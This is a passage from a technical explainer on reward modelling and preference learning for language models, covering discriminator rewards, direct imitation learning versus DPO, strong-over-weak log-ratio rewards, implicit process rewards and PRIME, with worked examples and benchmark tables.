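| DeepMath: general mathematics problems | 7 billion | 8.2 points of accuracy |
| Poetry: win rate against expert poems, with GPT-5 as judge | 7 billion | 19.1 points |

The baselines included supervised fine-tuning, fine-tuning on answers with added explanations, and three rounds of DPO with expert answers as the preferred responses. On Countdown, RARO nearly matched reinforcement learning with a verifier.

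Although the method uses no verifier, its mathematics results still depend partly on correct answers. The critic is given the expert's answer and the policy's, without labels. If the two agree, it can declare a tie, and if they differ, it has to work out which is right. The demonstrations therefore supply much of the information that a verifier would use. Poetry is the better test of the method's intended use, but the result there depends on one model's judgments.

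### What this adds to supervised fine-tuning

The usual theoretical case against supervised fine-tuning is that errors compound. The model is trained only on text that experts wrote, but when it generates, it continues its own text. One odd token can lead to a context unlike any demonstration, where further errors become more likely. Zeng and colleagues cite a result showing that the loss from this kind of imitation can grow with the square of the number of steps.

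Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of going wrong at each token while it is still on the experts' path. A 200-token response then contains an average of 0.2 bad tokens if the model recovers at once, and about 19 if it never recovers. Inverse reinforcement learning addresses this problem by training on the model's own responses. Sun and van der Schaar point out that this is easy for text because the next state is the current text plus the chosen token, so the model can generate responses without an expert or a simulator.

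Zeng and colleagues also cite newer work that limits this argument by showing that exactly minimising the fine-tuning loss gives guarantees that don't worsen with length. But nobody can minimise the loss exactly for a neural network, and Zeng and colleagues know of no study of how the remaining error affects the result.

The quadratic bound also stops mattering when the whole response counts as one action, as in PARED and RARO, because errors cannot compound over a single step. Supervised fine-tuning already minimises the divergence between the experts' and the model's distributions over whole responses, which is the sum of the average divergences at each token. If that sum is 0.02, Pinsker's inequality guarantees that the model produces any type of response at most 10 percentage points more often than the experts do, however long the responses are.

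Token errors still accumulate when we treat the response as one action. An average divergence of 0.0001 per token adds up to 0.02 over 200 tokens, but 0.001 per token adds up to 0.2, which weakens the guarantee to 32 points. A single reward for the whole response also doesn't identify which token caused the error. The practical advantage of PARED and RARO is that the model trains on its own text and gets a score for it, whatever the formal horizon.

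The size of this advantage depends on the starting model and the task. On Gemma, PARED after fine-tuning won 65.9% of decided head-to-head comparisons with the fine-tuned model, and the gain was concentrated in answers for children. On Qwen with 4,000 demonstrations, PARED without fine-tuning did worse than fine-tuning alone on the adult/child prompts but better on UltraFeedback. PARED also takes more compute, since 1,250 steps of 64 responses require generating 80,000 responses and scoring them with the evaluator, whereas fine-tuning made one pass over 4,000 demonstrations. The evidence supports using an adversarial reward after supervised fine-tuning more consistently than using it as a replacement, since adding it after fine-tuning raised the win rate in all three settings.

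### Whether the discriminator learns style or quality

A discriminator learns whatever separates the two sets of responses, and style is often the easiest difference to find. If 90% of expert answers open with a heading and 10% of the model's do, a heading alone adds log 9, or about 2.2, to the log-ratio reward. That is more than the gap of 1.07 between the best and worst answers in the running example.

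Inverse-RLignment reduces this risk by using the fine-tuned model's responses as the positive examples. The positive and negative examples then come from closely related models, so the discriminator can't rely on quirks of the demonstrations that the fine-tuned model didn't learn. But fine-tuning copies style very well, and a habit of using headings learned from the demonstrations would still distinguish the two models.

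Refitting is a better defence. Once the policy uses headings as often as the experts do, the ratio for headings is 1 and the reward for adding more disappears. The vanishing reward is an advantage here, because it stops the policy from exaggerating a habit it has already matched. But the policy may still learn the style first, and a discriminator that can't detect differences in quality will then provide no further reward.

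PARED gives its discriminator a restricted set of features that excludes headings. Wiliński and colleagues mention similar findings from VARL, a method that combines a discriminator with a verifier. VARL's discriminators exploited length and destabilised training when given raw stories, but were more stable with summarised features. Restricting the features also means that PARED can't learn any expert behaviour they leave out.

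Restricting the features didn't remove the influence of authorship either. In a separate experiment, the discriminator separated GPT-5.1's demonstrations from GPT-OSS-20B's responses with a pooled AUC of 0.875. When GPT-5.1 wrote both sets, one with the demonstration instructions and one with a neutral prompt, the AUC fell to 0.676. Much of the original separation was therefore probably due to which model wrote the response.

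Using the same kind of reward to select the best of 16 GPT-OSS-20B responses gave a win rate of only 58.2% against a random candidate. Wiliński and colleagues suggest that the candidates were too alike for selection to help much. A reward that partly measures authorship would also limit the gain from selection, since GPT-OSS-20B wrote all 16 candidates.

RARO's critic can reason about correctness, but it is rewarded only for identifying the expert's answer. In mathematics, a wrong answer is a strong clue, so identifying the expert and judging quality are nearly the same task. In open-ended writing the two tasks can differ, and a critic gets the same reward for recognising the expert's phrasing as for recognising a better poem. PARED uses demonstrations written by GPT-5.1 rather than by people, so its reward measures resemblance to GPT-5.1. A judge model that favours the same style would count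 that resemblance as quality.

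## Treating chosen responses as demonstrations

Developers could treat the chosen response in each preference pair as a demonstration to imitate and discard the rejected one. Xiao, Yuan and colleagues argue that RLHF and DPO already amount to imitating the chosen responses. They use this argument to derive direct imitation learning (DIL), which fits the density ratio of chosen to reference responses using the policy's own probabilities. Their claim holds for one way of collecting preference pairs, but not for the usual way.

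### From imitation to the Bradley–Terry loss

The argument begins with the policy that is optimal for a reward r at beta = 1:

```
pi_r(y|x) = pi_ref(y|x) × exp r(x, y) / Z_r(x)
```

This is an energy-based model, meaning that a score determines each probability up to a normalising constant. Xiao, Yuan and colleagues fit it to the chosen responses by minimising the forward KL divergence, as supervised fine-tuning does. Leaving out a constant, the loss for a prompt is

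```
-E_chosen[r(x, y)] + log Z_r(x)
```

The first term rewards chosen responses, and the second stops the loss from falling when every reward rises together. Z_r is a sum over all possible responses, so the next step estimates it from the two responses in the pair, as ½[exp r(x, y_w) + exp r(x, y_l)]. The loss for the pair becomes

```
-r(x, y_w) + log[exp r(x, y_w) + exp r(x, y_l)] - log 2
    = -log sigma(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)) - log 2
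```

This is the Bradley–Terry loss minus a constant, so fitting a reward model looks like imitating the chosen responses. Maximising the RLHF objective is equivalent to minimising the reverse KL divergence, KL(pi_theta || pi_r), so reinforcement learning then distils the energy-based model pi_r into an ordinary language model pi_theta.

The distillation step is exact if beta is 1 or the reward is already divided by beta. The weak point is estimating Z_r from only two responses.

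### Where the equivalence fails

If both responses in each pair are drawn independently from pi_ref, the chosen responses follow the distribution 2 × pi_ref × w, where w is a response's average win rate. The exact forward-KL fit to this distribution gives r = log(2w) plus a constant for each prompt. Since a win rate can't exceed 1, log(2w) can't exceed log 2, or about 0.69, whereas Bradley–Terry rewards have no upper bound.

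The next table shows the difference for a prompt where nearly all of the reference's responses have a reward of 0.

| Bradley–Terry reward | Win rate | log(2w) | Log-odds of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.9933 | 0.6864 | 5 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.6931 | 10 |

Two responses with Bradley–Terry rewards of 5 and 10 differ by only about 0.007 in log win rate. Both almost always win, so they are almost equally over-represented among the winners, and a method that only imitates winners gets little signal for separating them.

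The two-sample estimate loses this ceiling because of the logarithm. Two draws from pi_ref give an unbiased estimate of Z_r, but the logarithm of that estimate is too low on average. Suppose the response with a reward of 10 has a reference probability of 1 in 10,000. The true log Z_r is 1.16, because exp(10) is about 22,000. A pair almost never contains that response, so the average two-sample estimate of log Z_r is about 0.002. The pairwise loss therefore omits almost all of the large penalty that the exact loss applies for giving a rare response a high reward.

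Under the Bradley–Terry model, the exact fit and the preference reward agree only when all responses have the same reward. Agreement requires w/exp(r) to be the same for every response, but this quantity is the average of 1/[exp r(y) + exp r(y')] over opponents y', which falls as r(y) rises.

Win rates still rank the responses in the same order as rewards, since a higher reward always means a higher average win rate. When rewards are close together, differences in log win rate are about half the differences in reward. In the running example, C's reward exceeds A's by 1.07, while its log win rate exceeds A's by 0.48. Imitating the winners is therefore similar to RLHF with beta = 2. The chosen distribution is (0.40, 0.34, 0.26), and the optimal policy at beta = 2 is (0.40, 0.33, 0.27).

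Developers usually set beta far below 1 in DPO. At beta = 0.1, the optimal policy in the example answers C 97% of the time. C makes up only 26% of the chosen responses, so it would be misleading to say that the policy imitates them.

### When the losers are independent samples

The same loss does estimate the ratio of chosen to reference responses if each winner is paired with an independent response from pi_ref. *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) derives it this way from ranking noise contrastive estimation, a method for fitting models whose normalising constant is unknown. The method takes one observation from the target distribution and M independent "noise" samples from a proposal distribution, and trains the model to pick the real observation out of the M + 1 candidates. With M = 1, the loss has the same form as DPO's.

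Ordinary preference pairs don't meet the independence requirement. The loser of a comparison is in the data because it lost to that particular winner, so it isn't equivalent to a fresh draw. In the example, DPO with real losers and beta = 1 leads to (0.30, 0.35, 0.35). If developers replaced every loser with a new response from pi_ref, regardless of whether it was better or worse than the winner, the same loss would lead to the chosen distribution, (0.40, 0.34, 0.26).

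Chen and colleagues also treat the preferred response as a sample from the optimal policy. In ordinary pairs, that response comes from the chosen distribution, which in this example is less selective than the optimal policy.

Xiao, Yuan and colleagues argue similarly that DPO is a special case of DIL. They use contrastive predictive coding, another name for this kind of classification loss, and assume that the loser comes from pi_ref. Their final formula includes DPO's beta, but substituting the policy's log-ratio into the preceding equations leaves no beta, so the match is exact only at beta = 1. With independent losers and beta = 0.1, DPO's loss would give a policy proportional to pi_ref × (chosen/pi_ref)^10, or about (0.02, 0.24, 0.74) in the example.

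Agent training can come closer to meeting the independence condition. *Turn-level Multiscale Density Ratio Estimation for LLM Agents* describes a common recipe in which an expert supplies the preferred trajectory (the full sequence of actions and observations) and the fine-tuned model supplies the rejected one. The paper applies DIL with more weight on turns where the reference model has low confidence. It states that its loss assumes the rejected trajectories come from pi_ref, but its procedure keeps only the reference model's failures. If the reference model succeeds half the time, half of its distribution is missing from the rejected trajectories, and the estimated ratio can grow without limit on those successes.

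### Direct imitation learning

DIL minimises the reverse KL divergence to the chosen distribution. As with expert demonstrations, this amounts to the RLHF objective with beta = 1, here with log(chosen/pi_ref) as the reward. The optimal policy is the chosen distribution, so the partition function equals 1. Xiao, Yuan and colleagues emphasise this because it leaves no unknown constant for a pairwise comparison to cancel. They can set r = pi_theta/pi_ref and fit it directly to chosen/pi_ref with a Bregman loss, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

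That loss needs samples from the chosen distribution and from pi_ref, but DIL uses the rejected response in place of the pi_ref sample. The table below gives the three versions, where r_w and r_l are the ratios at the chosen and rejected responses. The last two columns give the weight on the gradient that makes the chosen response more likely and the weight on the gradient that makes the rejected response less likely.

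| Loss | Loss per pair | Weight on winner | Weight on loser |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSIF | ½ r_l² - r_w | r_w | r_l² |
| KL | r_l - log r_w | 1 | r_l |
| Logistic | log(1 + r_l) + log(1 + 1/r_w) | 1/(1 + r_w) | r_l/(1 + r_l) |

Each of these losses scores the two responses separately, unlike DPO's loss, which stays the same if both responses become half as likely. The KL loss gives the winner a constant upward push, while the logistic loss pushes harder when the winner is less likely than under pi_ref.

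LSIF, which Xiao, Yuan and colleagues use by default, behaves in the opposite way. If every token of a 200-token winner becomes 2% less likely, r_w falls to 0.018, and the push to make the winner more likely again falls to 0.018 times its starting value. If every token of a loser of the same length becomes 2% more likely, r_l rises to about 52, and the downward push grows to about 2,750 times its starting value. This makes the formula as printed an awkward choice for long responses.

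### Rejected responses in place of reference samples

Xiao, Yuan and colleagues justify the substitution on practical grounds. The loss raises the ratio on chosen responses and lowers it on rejected ones, as desired, and the method does well in their experiments. But the substitution changes the target ratio from chosen/pi_ref to chosen/rejected. For pairs sampled from pi_ref, this changes the target from 2w to w/(1 - w), the odds of winning.

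The change removes the ceiling on the reward. In the earlier table, the log-odds of winning recover the full gap of 5 between the responses with rewards 5 and 10. The rejected responses therefore restore the information lost by imitating only the winners, but the policy is no longer trained to match the chosen distribution.

It also invalidates the argument about the partition function, because the odds w/(1 - w) average more than 1 over the reference's responses unless all of them have the same win rate. As with p+/p-, no policy can match such a target, and the choice of loss determines which policy training favors instead.

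For pairs from pi_ref in the running example, the average is only 1.09, and the compromise is mild. The table assumes unlimited data.

| Policy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact imitation of chosen responses | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| RLHF or DPO optimum, beta = 1 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| DIL with LSIF | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| DIL with the KL loss | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| DIL with the logistic loss | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.33 |

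When rejected responses are in the denominator, all three versions of DIL end up much closer to the preference optimum than to the distribution they are meant to imitate. This may explain part of the method's success. Annotators would approve about 55% of responses from a perfect imitator and about 60% from DIL with LSIF.

The distortion is much worse when the chosen and rejected responses differ more. With p+ and p- in their place, an unconstrained fit would give C a probability of 0.2 × 7 = 1.4, which is why the extreme LSIF policy described earlier never answers A.

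Real preference datasets can resemble this second case. Chen and colleagues note that developers often choose the rejected response to maximise its rating gap with the preferred one. Rejected responses chosen this way are a poor substitute for typical reference responses.

If both responses in each pair come from pi_ref, a simple correction to DIL needs no new data. The winners and losers, pooled without their labels, are reference samples, so the denominator should be estimated from both. For LSIF, the corrected loss is ¼(r_w² + r_l²) - r_w, and its optimum is the chosen distribution. RDRO uses the same pooling when developers split pairs into individually labeled responses and set alpha to 0.5. The correction would make DIL imitate the chosen distribution more faithfully, but in this example it would also lower the approval rate.

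### Benchmark results

Xiao, Yuan and colleagues trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B models on UltraFeedback and compared DIL with seven other preference methods. They say they tuned each baseline, and they used LSIF for DIL unless otherwise stated. The table shows accuracy on three of their six benchmarks. BBH is BIG-Bench Hard, and ARC is a set of science questions. "SFT" is the model after supervised fine-tuning but before preference training, and CPO is a related method that uses no reference model.

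| Method | Mistral: BBH | GSM8K | ARC | Llama 3: BBH | GSM8K | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 41.3 | 28.1 | 58.3 | 46.2 | 46.3 | 60.2 |
| DPO | 43.3 | 21.8 | 61.3 | 47.8 | 38.7 | 64.4 |
| SimPO | 42.9 | 22.2 | 62.6 | 48.4 | 31.5 | 65.2 |
| KTO | 42.4 | 36.6 | 62.4 | 47.9 | 39.0 | 63.2 |
| CPO | 42.1 | 33.1 | 57.0 | 47.2 | 46.9 | 61.7 |
| DIL | 43.6 | 32.2 | 63.3 | 48.8 | 49.0 | 65.4 |

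The clearest result is on GSM8K, where DPO and SimPO lost between 6 and 15 points relative to SFT, while DIL gained 4 points on Mistral and almost 3 on Llama. On Llama, DIL had the highest score on all six benchmarks, though some of its leads were tiny, such as 0.2 points over SLiC, another baseline, on GSM8K. On Mistral, KTO's average over the six benchmarks was slightly higher than DIL's (35.7 against 35.6) because KTO did much better on GSM8K.

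Preserving mathematical ability isn't evidence that the policy matched the chosen distribution, because a loss that separately raises the probability of the chosen response could have this benefit whatever its exact target. UltraFeedback's responses came from other models, so neither the chosen nor the rejected responses were samples from pi_ref.

LSIF was not the best of the three losses. Xiao, Yuan and colleagues compared them on four benchmarks for each model:

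| Loss | Mistral average | Llama 3 average | Best scores out of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSIF | 30.7 | 36.3 | 1 |
| KL | 30.4 | 37.2 | 3 |
| Logistic | 31.2 | 37.7 | 4 |

The logistic loss had the highest average on both models. Much of its lead on Llama comes from MUSR, a test of multi-step reasoning about stories, where it scored 47.4 against 43.0 for the KL loss and 42.8 for LSIF. The other differences are mostly small.

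### Evidence that the policies went beyond imitation

A second set of experiments used Pythia-2.8b to summarise Reddit posts and to answer prompts from Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset. GPT-4 compared the trained model's responses with those of the SFT model and with the dataset's chosen responses.

| Win rate (%) | Summaries: against SFT | Summaries: against chosen | Dialogue: against SFT | Dialogue: against chosen |
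|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 71.2 | 57.6 | 69.3 | 59.4 |
| CPO | 73.1 | 58.9 | 72.3 | 63.4 |
| DIL | 75.5 | 60.3 | 73.3 | 65.0 |

A perfect imitator of the chosen responses would win 50% of comparisons with them, because both sides would come from the same distribution. DIL won 60% and 65%. DIL also started from the SFT model, which had already trained on the chosen responses. If that training had succeeded completely, the ratio chosen/pi_ref would equal 1 for every response, and an exact version of DIL would leave the model unchanged. But DIL beat the SFT model about three times in four.

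Some of this gain may come from correcting what fine-tuning missed, and GPT-4's preferences may differ from the original annotators'. The sampling settings matter too, because favouring the most probable tokens can produce better text than sampling at random from the learned distribution. Still, we would expect these results if the rejected responses helped the policy learn to write better responses than the chosen ones. *Why do we need RLHF*, a post on the Alignment Forum, says the advantage of RLHF over imitation is that it can outperform the dataset, but doubts how much this matters in practice. The advantage was measurable in these two tasks, at least with GPT-4 as the judge.

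On Mistral, the likelihood of chosen responses fell steadily during training under DPO and SimPO. Xiao, Yuan and colleagues say that DIL prevents this decline, but in the caption to their plots they say only that DIL's decline was the smallest. The gap between chosen and rejected responses widened under all the methods. A policy moving towards the chosen distribution should make chosen responses more likely on average, so the declines also suggest that none of these runs imitated the chosen responses successfully.

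Xiao, Yuan and colleagues blame the decline for the poor mathematics scores of DPO and SimPO, and the GSM8K results are consistent with that. But a decline isn't always a fault. In the running example, the average log-probability of a chosen response is -1.104 under pi_ref and rises to -1.083 under perfect imitation. At the preference optimum for beta = 1 it falls to -1.112, because the optimal policy produces fewer As, which are common among the winners. Annotators would still approve more of that policy's responses than of the imitator's.

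## Reading a reward off two existing models

The methods described so far fit a density ratio to data. A pair of existing models, one better aligned than the other, gives a log-ratio without any fitting:

```
r(x, y) = log pi_strong(y|x) - log pi_weak(y|x)
```

Computing the reward takes one forward pass through each model, without generating any text. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2024) proposed this reward in *Dr. SoW*, short for "density ratio of strong over weak", as a cheap way to label preference pairs. DPO's implicit reward is the special case in which the strong model is the DPO policy and the weak model is its reference.

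### Two short answers, token by token

Suppose the prompt is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the candidates are "Canberra." and "The capital of Australia is Sydney." The table uses made-up log-probabilities and leaves out the token that ends a response.

| Answer | Token | Strong | Weak | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Canberra | -1.2 | -1.9 | 0.7 |
| Short | . | -0.1 | -0.3 | 0.2 |
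| **Short** | **Total** | **-1.3** | **-2.2** | **0.9** |
| Long | The | -0.5 | -1.2 | 0.7 |
| Long | capital | -0.2 | -0.6 | 0.4 |
| Long | of | -0.1 | -0.4 | 0.3 |
| Long | Australia | -0.1 | -0.3 | 0.2 |
| Long | is | -0.1 | -0.5 | 0.4 |
| Long | Sydney | -3.5 | -2.5 | -1.0 |
| Long | . | -0.1 | -0.3 | 0.2 |
| **Long** | **Total** | **-4.6** | **-5.8** | **1.2** |

The long answer gets the higher reward although it is wrong. "Sydney" lowers its reward by 1.0, but the other six tokens raise it by 2.2 because the strong model is more likely to write a full sentence.

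Longer responses can get higher or lower rewards, depending on which model wrote them. The average reward over the strong model's responses is a KL divergence, which grows as the text gets longer, while the average over the weak model's responses is the negative of a KL divergence and falls with length.

Dividing by the number of tokens gives 0.45 for the short answer and 0.17 for the long one, which puts them in the right order. But the result is no longer a log density ratio, and one serious error lowers the score less in a longer answer. Xu and colleagues keep the sum and apply a length threshold when choosing rejected responses for training.

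### The strong-over-weak hypothesis

Xu and colleagues measured a model's alignment by its score on ArenaHard, where a judge model compares its answers with a baseline's. They measured a reward's quality on RewardBench, a set of about 2,850 prompts, each with one response that people verified as better than another. Across 221 pairs of models, 100 from the Llama 8B family and 121 from Mistral 7B, they report a strong correlation between the gap in alignment within a pair and the reward's RewardBench score. They call this relationship the strong-over-weak hypothesis. When the gap was near zero, the reward's accuracy was about 50%, the same as guessing.

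The number of pairs overstates the evidence. Xu and colleagues list 10 Llama models and 11 Mistral models, so the totals of 100 and 121 count every pair in both orders and also pair each model with itself. Without these repeats and self-pairings, there are 45 Llama pairs and 55 Mistral pairs. Swapping the models in a pair reverses every ranking, so a score of 70% becomes 30%. A plot with both orders would therefore show a strong correlation if putting the better-aligned model in the numerator helped, even if a larger gap in alignment brought no further benefit.

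A more informative test used models from several rounds of DPO, where each round's reference is the previous round's policy. DPO's theory favours the ratio of neighbouring rounds, but putting the original base model in the denominator consistently gave higher scores. One likely reason is that the log-ratios add up:

```
log(round 2 / base) = log(round 2 / round 1) + log(round 1 / round 0)
                      + log(round 0 / SFT) + log(SFT / base)
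```

The ratio to the base model combines what every round learned, whereas the last ratio alone reflects only one round's changes.

A larger gap can also make the reward worse. These are the RewardBench scores for three related Mistral models:

| Ratio | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO over SFT | 92.2 | 60.5 | 82.4 | 73.8 | 77.2 |
| DPO over base | 89.9 | 65.6 | 62.8 | 71.9 | 71.9 |
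| SFT over base | 79.6 | 65.6 | 52.8 | 70.0 | 67.0 |

Although the base model is the weakest of the three, using it instead of the SFT model as the denominator for the DPO model lowers the overall score by 5 points. The ratio of DPO to base includes the ratio of SFT to base, which is almost useless on safety. The gap in strength between the two models therefore matters less than what the training between them rewarded. Xu and colleagues recommend a denominator without preference tuning, either a base or an SFT model, and these results are a reason to try both.

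### Adapting the reward with prompts

Dr. SoW adapts the ratio to a domain by giving both models extra instructions, along with an example question that has a good answer, a bad answer and an explanation. Mixtral 8x7B classifies each prompt as safety, code and mathematics, or chat, and chat prompts get no additions. These additions raised the RewardBench score of the DPO-over-SFT pair from 77.2 to 82.6. The best trained reward model built on Mistral 7B scored 80.4, GPT-4-turbo as a judge scored 85.2, and the trained reward model ArmoRM scored 90.4. The DPO model scored 50.0 when Xu and colleagues gave it the same instructions and asked it to judge directly.

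Matching prompts to domains explains little of this gain. The single sentence "You are a helpful AI assistant" raised the score to 80.1, mostly by adding 14 points on reasoning. Using the instructions for hard chat on every prompt gave 83.5, better than the sorting system. Xu and colleagues compared prompt versions on RewardBench itself, so the final scores are probably somewhat too high.

### Training on the labels

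To test the labels in training, Xu and colleagues sampled 32 responses per UltraFeedback prompt from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They paired the highest-scoring response with a randomly chosen rejected one, then trained the same model with SimPO.

| Source of labels | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | ArenaHard (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 22.9 | 22.3 |
| SFT over base | 23.3 | 23.5 |
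| SFT over base, adapted prompts | 27.5 | 30.4 |
| DPO over SFT | 39.9 | 34.6 |
| DPO over SFT, adapted prompts | 40.7 | 37.4 |
| ArmoRM | 55.2 | 30.6 |

The DPO-over-SFT labels clearly improved the model, but whether they beat ArmoRM's depends on the benchmark. The model trained with adapted prompts wrote answers about 35% longer than the ArmoRM-trained model's, and the ArenaHard scores are not adjusted for length. Instructions for safety alone produced the longest answers and the highest ArenaHard score, 39.4%, but the score on length-controlled AlpacaEval was only 30.0%. Length may therefore explain much of the lead over ArmoRM on ArenaHard.

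When the two models were an SFT model and its base model, neither of which had preference training, the unadapted labels barely helped. Dr. SoW avoids the cost of new labels mainly by reusing preference information already trained into the stronger model.

RewardBench scores are an imperfect guide to training results. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top reward models of the time, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to give worse results after RLHF. *RewardBench 2* (2025) is a harder version of the test. According to *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), it has 1,865 cases in six subsets, five of which require a reward model to pick the one good response out of four. If comparisons between the good response and each of the other three were independent, a reward with 82.6% accuracy on pairs would succeed 56% of the time, so scores on the two versions aren't comparable.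 *RewardBench 2* reports that its scores strongly predict performance in best-of-N sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of N responses, but that a high score isn't sufficient for good RLHF training.

### Rewards for intermediate steps

The same log-ratio can score a partial response. In mathematics, an outcome reward scores a finished solution, while a process reward scores each step. Process rewards normally need labels for every step. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) show in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* that a log-ratio trained only on finished solutions provides them too. Add up the ratios over the first t tokens:

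```
q_t = sum over i ≤ t of beta × log[pi_theta(y_i|x, y_<i) / pi_ref(y_i|x, y_<i)]
    = beta × log E_ref[ exp(r(x, y)/beta) given the first t tokens ]
```

The second line follows because exp(r/beta) is pi_theta/pi_ref for the whole response, which equals the ratio for the first t tokens times the ratio for the rest. Like the ratio for a whole response, the ratio for the rest averages 1 over continuations from pi_ref, so only the ratio for the first t tokens remains.

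The partial sum q_t therefore measures how well the reference model's continuations from that point would score. It lies between their average and highest rewards, and a smaller beta moves it towards the highest. The reward for a step is the change in q_t over that step.

For example, suppose pi_ref starts a solution with step S or step T equally often. It reaches the right answer 80% of the time after S and 20% of the time after T. Let beta be 1, and let pi_theta/pi_ref be 1.8 for every right solution and 0.2 for every wrong one. After S, the average ratio is 0.8 × 1.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 1.48, so the reward for S is log 1.48, or 0.39. The same calculation gives T a reward of log 0.52, or -0.65, without anyone having labelled either step.

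The identity holds for any two language models over the same tokens, so it can't show that the reward is correct. If the final reward favours wrong solutions, the step rewards will favour steps that lead to them.

Yuan, Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 33,000 mathematics questions with eight solutions each, labelled only as right or wrong. They then used the step rewards to choose among 4, 16 or 64 solutions, written by three models, to problems from the MATH benchmark.

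| Method of choosing | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Log-ratio trained with DPO | 50.4 |
| Log-ratio trained with cross-entropy on single labels | 48.4 |
| Log-ratio trained with KTO | 45.7 |
| Best existing open process reward models | 49.1 |
| Math-Shepherd, retrained on the same questions | 47.8 |
| Llama's own log-probability, with no reward training | 45.8 |

Math-Shepherd labels each step by sampling continuations from it, which took about 39 times as much computation as the cross-entropy version of implicit process rewards. Implicit process rewards are modestly more accurate, so the saving in computation is the stronger argument for them. The choice of loss also matters, since KTO did no better than the untrained model's log-probability.

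The DPO version was the best at choosing solutions, but its own accuracy at solving MATH problems fell from 45.2% to 25.8%. Removing pi_ref, the denominator, from both training and scoring left the average at about 50%, so it contributed little here. Yuan, Li and colleagues limit this finding to strong starting models that have already had preference training.

### PRIME

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) use these step rewards for reinforcement learning in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (PRIME). The policy, the reward model and the frozen reference all start as copies of one fine-tuned model. Each training step has four parts:

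1. The policy writes four solutions to each problem, and a program checks the final answers or runs tests on the code.
2. The reward model and the reference score every token by their log-ratio, with beta = 0.05.
3. The reward model trains on the new right-or-wrong results.
4. The policy trains on the token rewards plus the checked outcome, each measured relative to the other solutions to the same problem.

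Cui and colleagues found that updating the reward model during training was essential, much as refitting the discriminator was for PARED's length problem.

Training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with PRIME for 592 steps raised its average score on seven mathematics and coding benchmarks from 28.8 to 43.9. A fairer comparison is with training on outcomes alone, which averaged 36.9 at 240 steps, when PRIME averaged 41.0. The token rewards therefore added about 4 points, and the rest of the early gain came from ordinary reinforcement learning. PRIME also reached the outcome-only run's final training reward in 2.5 times fewer steps.

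PRIME needs a way to check outcomes. Cui and colleagues used the fraction of tests passed for code, but *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) describes PRIME as limited to binary outcomes. For agents, that paper instead trains the log-ratio on pairs of trajectories, with the previous policy as the reference. Errors in step rewards can also accumulate. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes PURE, a method that uses the lowest step reward instead of the sum, so that the policy can't make up for a bad step by collecting many inflated rewards.

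### Why implicit rewards can generalise worse

A separately trained reward model is usually a language model with a small added output layer, which computes one score from the model's internal representation of the whole response. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared such explicit rewards with DPO's implicit reward in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, using three models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. The two were about equally accurate on held-out data from the training source. On data from other sources, the explicit reward was more accurate in more than 90% of comparisons, with an average lead of 3 percentage points and a maximum of 7.

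The explicit reward also gave better results in training. Lin and colleagues ran two further rounds of DPO on a 2-billion-parameter model with labels from each kind of reward. The length-controlled win rate rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with labels from the explicit reward, but only to 11.1% with labels from the implicit one.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) propose a mechanism in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* An explicit reward depends on the model's internal representation of a response. Responses with similar meanings tend to have similar representations, so raising the reward of one tends to raise the rewards of the others. An implicit reward depends on the probabilities of particular tokens, which compete because they sum to one. Training that makes "Yes" more likely as the first word can make "Absolutely" less likely, even though both express agreement.

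Razin and colleagues confirmed this with an extreme test. They trained both kinds of reward to prefer four phrasings of agreement over four of disagreement, then tested them on paraphrases of those responses. The explicit reward was right every time, while the implicit reward was right about 2% of the time, far worse than guessing.

They also trained six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on two real datasets, with these average accuracies:

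| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same source | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| UltraFeedback | Paraphrased or translated responses | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| RewardMATH | Same source | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics in a different form | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 0.51 | 0.52 |

Implicit rewards did worse when the wording changed but not when the subject changed, and they did clearly better when moved from chat to mathematics and code. Lin and colleagues found that implicit rewards also did worse when the data came from a different source, but their other sources were mostly chat, instructions and summaries. Razin and colleagues do not explain why implicit rewards did better in new domains.

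Another proposed explanation is that an implicit reward model has to learn to write good answers, which is harder than recognising them. Razin and colleagues tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. The implicit reward identified valid routes with 99.3% accuracy, slightly better than the explicit reward, although its model couldn't generate any. Their proof of the token mechanism assumes fixed representations and one-token responses, so the experiments are the main evidence for longer text.

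The same weakness probably affects Dr. SoW, because its reward also comes from token probabilities. The 14-point change on reasoning from one generic sentence shows how sensitive those probabilities can be to context.

### When to use two existing models

The method suits developers who need many labels and have no good reward model that fits their domain or licence. The two models should come from the same family, and preferably the strong one should be a preference-tuned version of the weak one, so that the ratio reflects that tuning rather than unrelated differences. They should also share a tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. If their tokenisers differ, developers can still compare totals for whole responses, but they can't subtract token by token or use the result as a step reward.

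The alignment gap between the two models should be large and come from training that rewarded the qualities the labels are meant to capture. A model tuned for polite conversation may score far higher than its base model on ArenaHard and still provide a poor reward for code. If a well-tested reward model exists for the task, it is usually the better choice, since it replaces two models with one and is less sensitive to wording.

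## Using the ratio as an importance weight

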